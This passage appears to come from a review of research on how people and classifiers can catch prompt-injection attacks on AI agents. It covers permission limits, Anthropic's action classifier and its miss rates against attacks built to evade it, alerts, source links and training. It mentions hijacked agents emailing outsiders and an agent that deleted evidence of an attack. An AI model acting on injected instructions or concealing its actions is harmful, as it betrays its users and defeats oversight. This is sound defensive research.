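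Another approach is to make narrow permissions easier to grant. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* lets users set limits, such as allowing email only to addresses at one company. Users chose limited permissions 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary design. Such a limit could stop a hijacked agent from emailing an outsider even if nobody notices the attack, but it would not stop a harmful message to a colleague.

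Writing rules in advance can also make reviewers worse at blocking overreach. Among the first 94 participants in the simulated-day experiment, those who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on each action. Only 16 participants were in the rules group, but even the smallest difference compatible with the data was about ten points.

Anthropic's solution is to have a classifier, rather than the user, judge most actions. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It caught 800 that people had approved and missed six that people had refused. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then tested it on artificial cases designed to get past it. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%.

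In a separate test of 72 injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each, no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models with the classifier on. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of the attacks had succeeded against the models without added safeguards. In late October, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most of its apps for several types of subscription. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

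### Alerts and easy ways to check

For attacks that a person must notice, the interrupting alert has the best measured results, though it helped much more with some tasks than others.

| Task | Notice at the start | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Travel | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

*How often participants noticed something odd in four of the nine tasks, from Li and colleagues.*

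Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. A person can look over a letter in a minute, but comparing travel prices or judging whether an email is genuine takes longer. This is plausible, and it would mean that an alert works best when the user can quickly confirm or dismiss it. However, they didn't measure the effort, and each figure for the alert seems to come from about 20 people. The attacks also left different traces: the cover letter contained an odd spelling that anyone could see, while the email agent had deleted the evidence.

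Alerts also depend on a detector. Li and colleagues showed the alert during tasks they had designed around an attack, and they didn't test incorrect alerts. A real detector would miss some attacks and raise false alarms about ordinary emails, and people might learn to dismiss its alerts as they dismiss permission requests.

Alerts and reminders may have a drawback even when they are right. Participants who saw them and still missed the attack often reported more trust in AI afterwards. One said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety".

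### Showing where a claim or action came from

If a summary linked each statement to its source, the office manager could click on the sentence about soup and find that it came from an instruction on page three. A similar link could show which email had led the agent to send a message. Li and colleagues recommend this kind of record, and Tang and colleagues suggest marking on the page which parts the agent read and which options it considered. Neither group tested whether its suggestion helps people detect attacks.

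There is some reason to expect that it would. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied based their understanding of an agent on what they could inspect, such as changed files, logs and the agent's stated reasoning, and were much less sure about what it did out of view. But the evidence also has to be easy to interpret. In the programming study, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

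### Training by exposure

Li and colleagues also propose training people with simulated attacks. More than 90% of the participants who noticed an attack with the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future. But these participants had already done better than most, and the researchers didn't test them again. How often participants said they checked AI output was also unrelated to what they noticed, so saying they would be more cautious is weak evidence that they would detect attacks better later.

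In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the next, after seeing which of their solutions had failed. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, and their confidence hardly changed, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Practice may explain some of the gain, since there was no comparison group without the feedback.

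The effect of a single failure may wear off quickly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they had done a task with correct code in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds, a yearly training session would do little for someone whose agent works properly nearly every day. No published experiment has trained people to spot injections and then tested them weeks later with one they weren't expecting.
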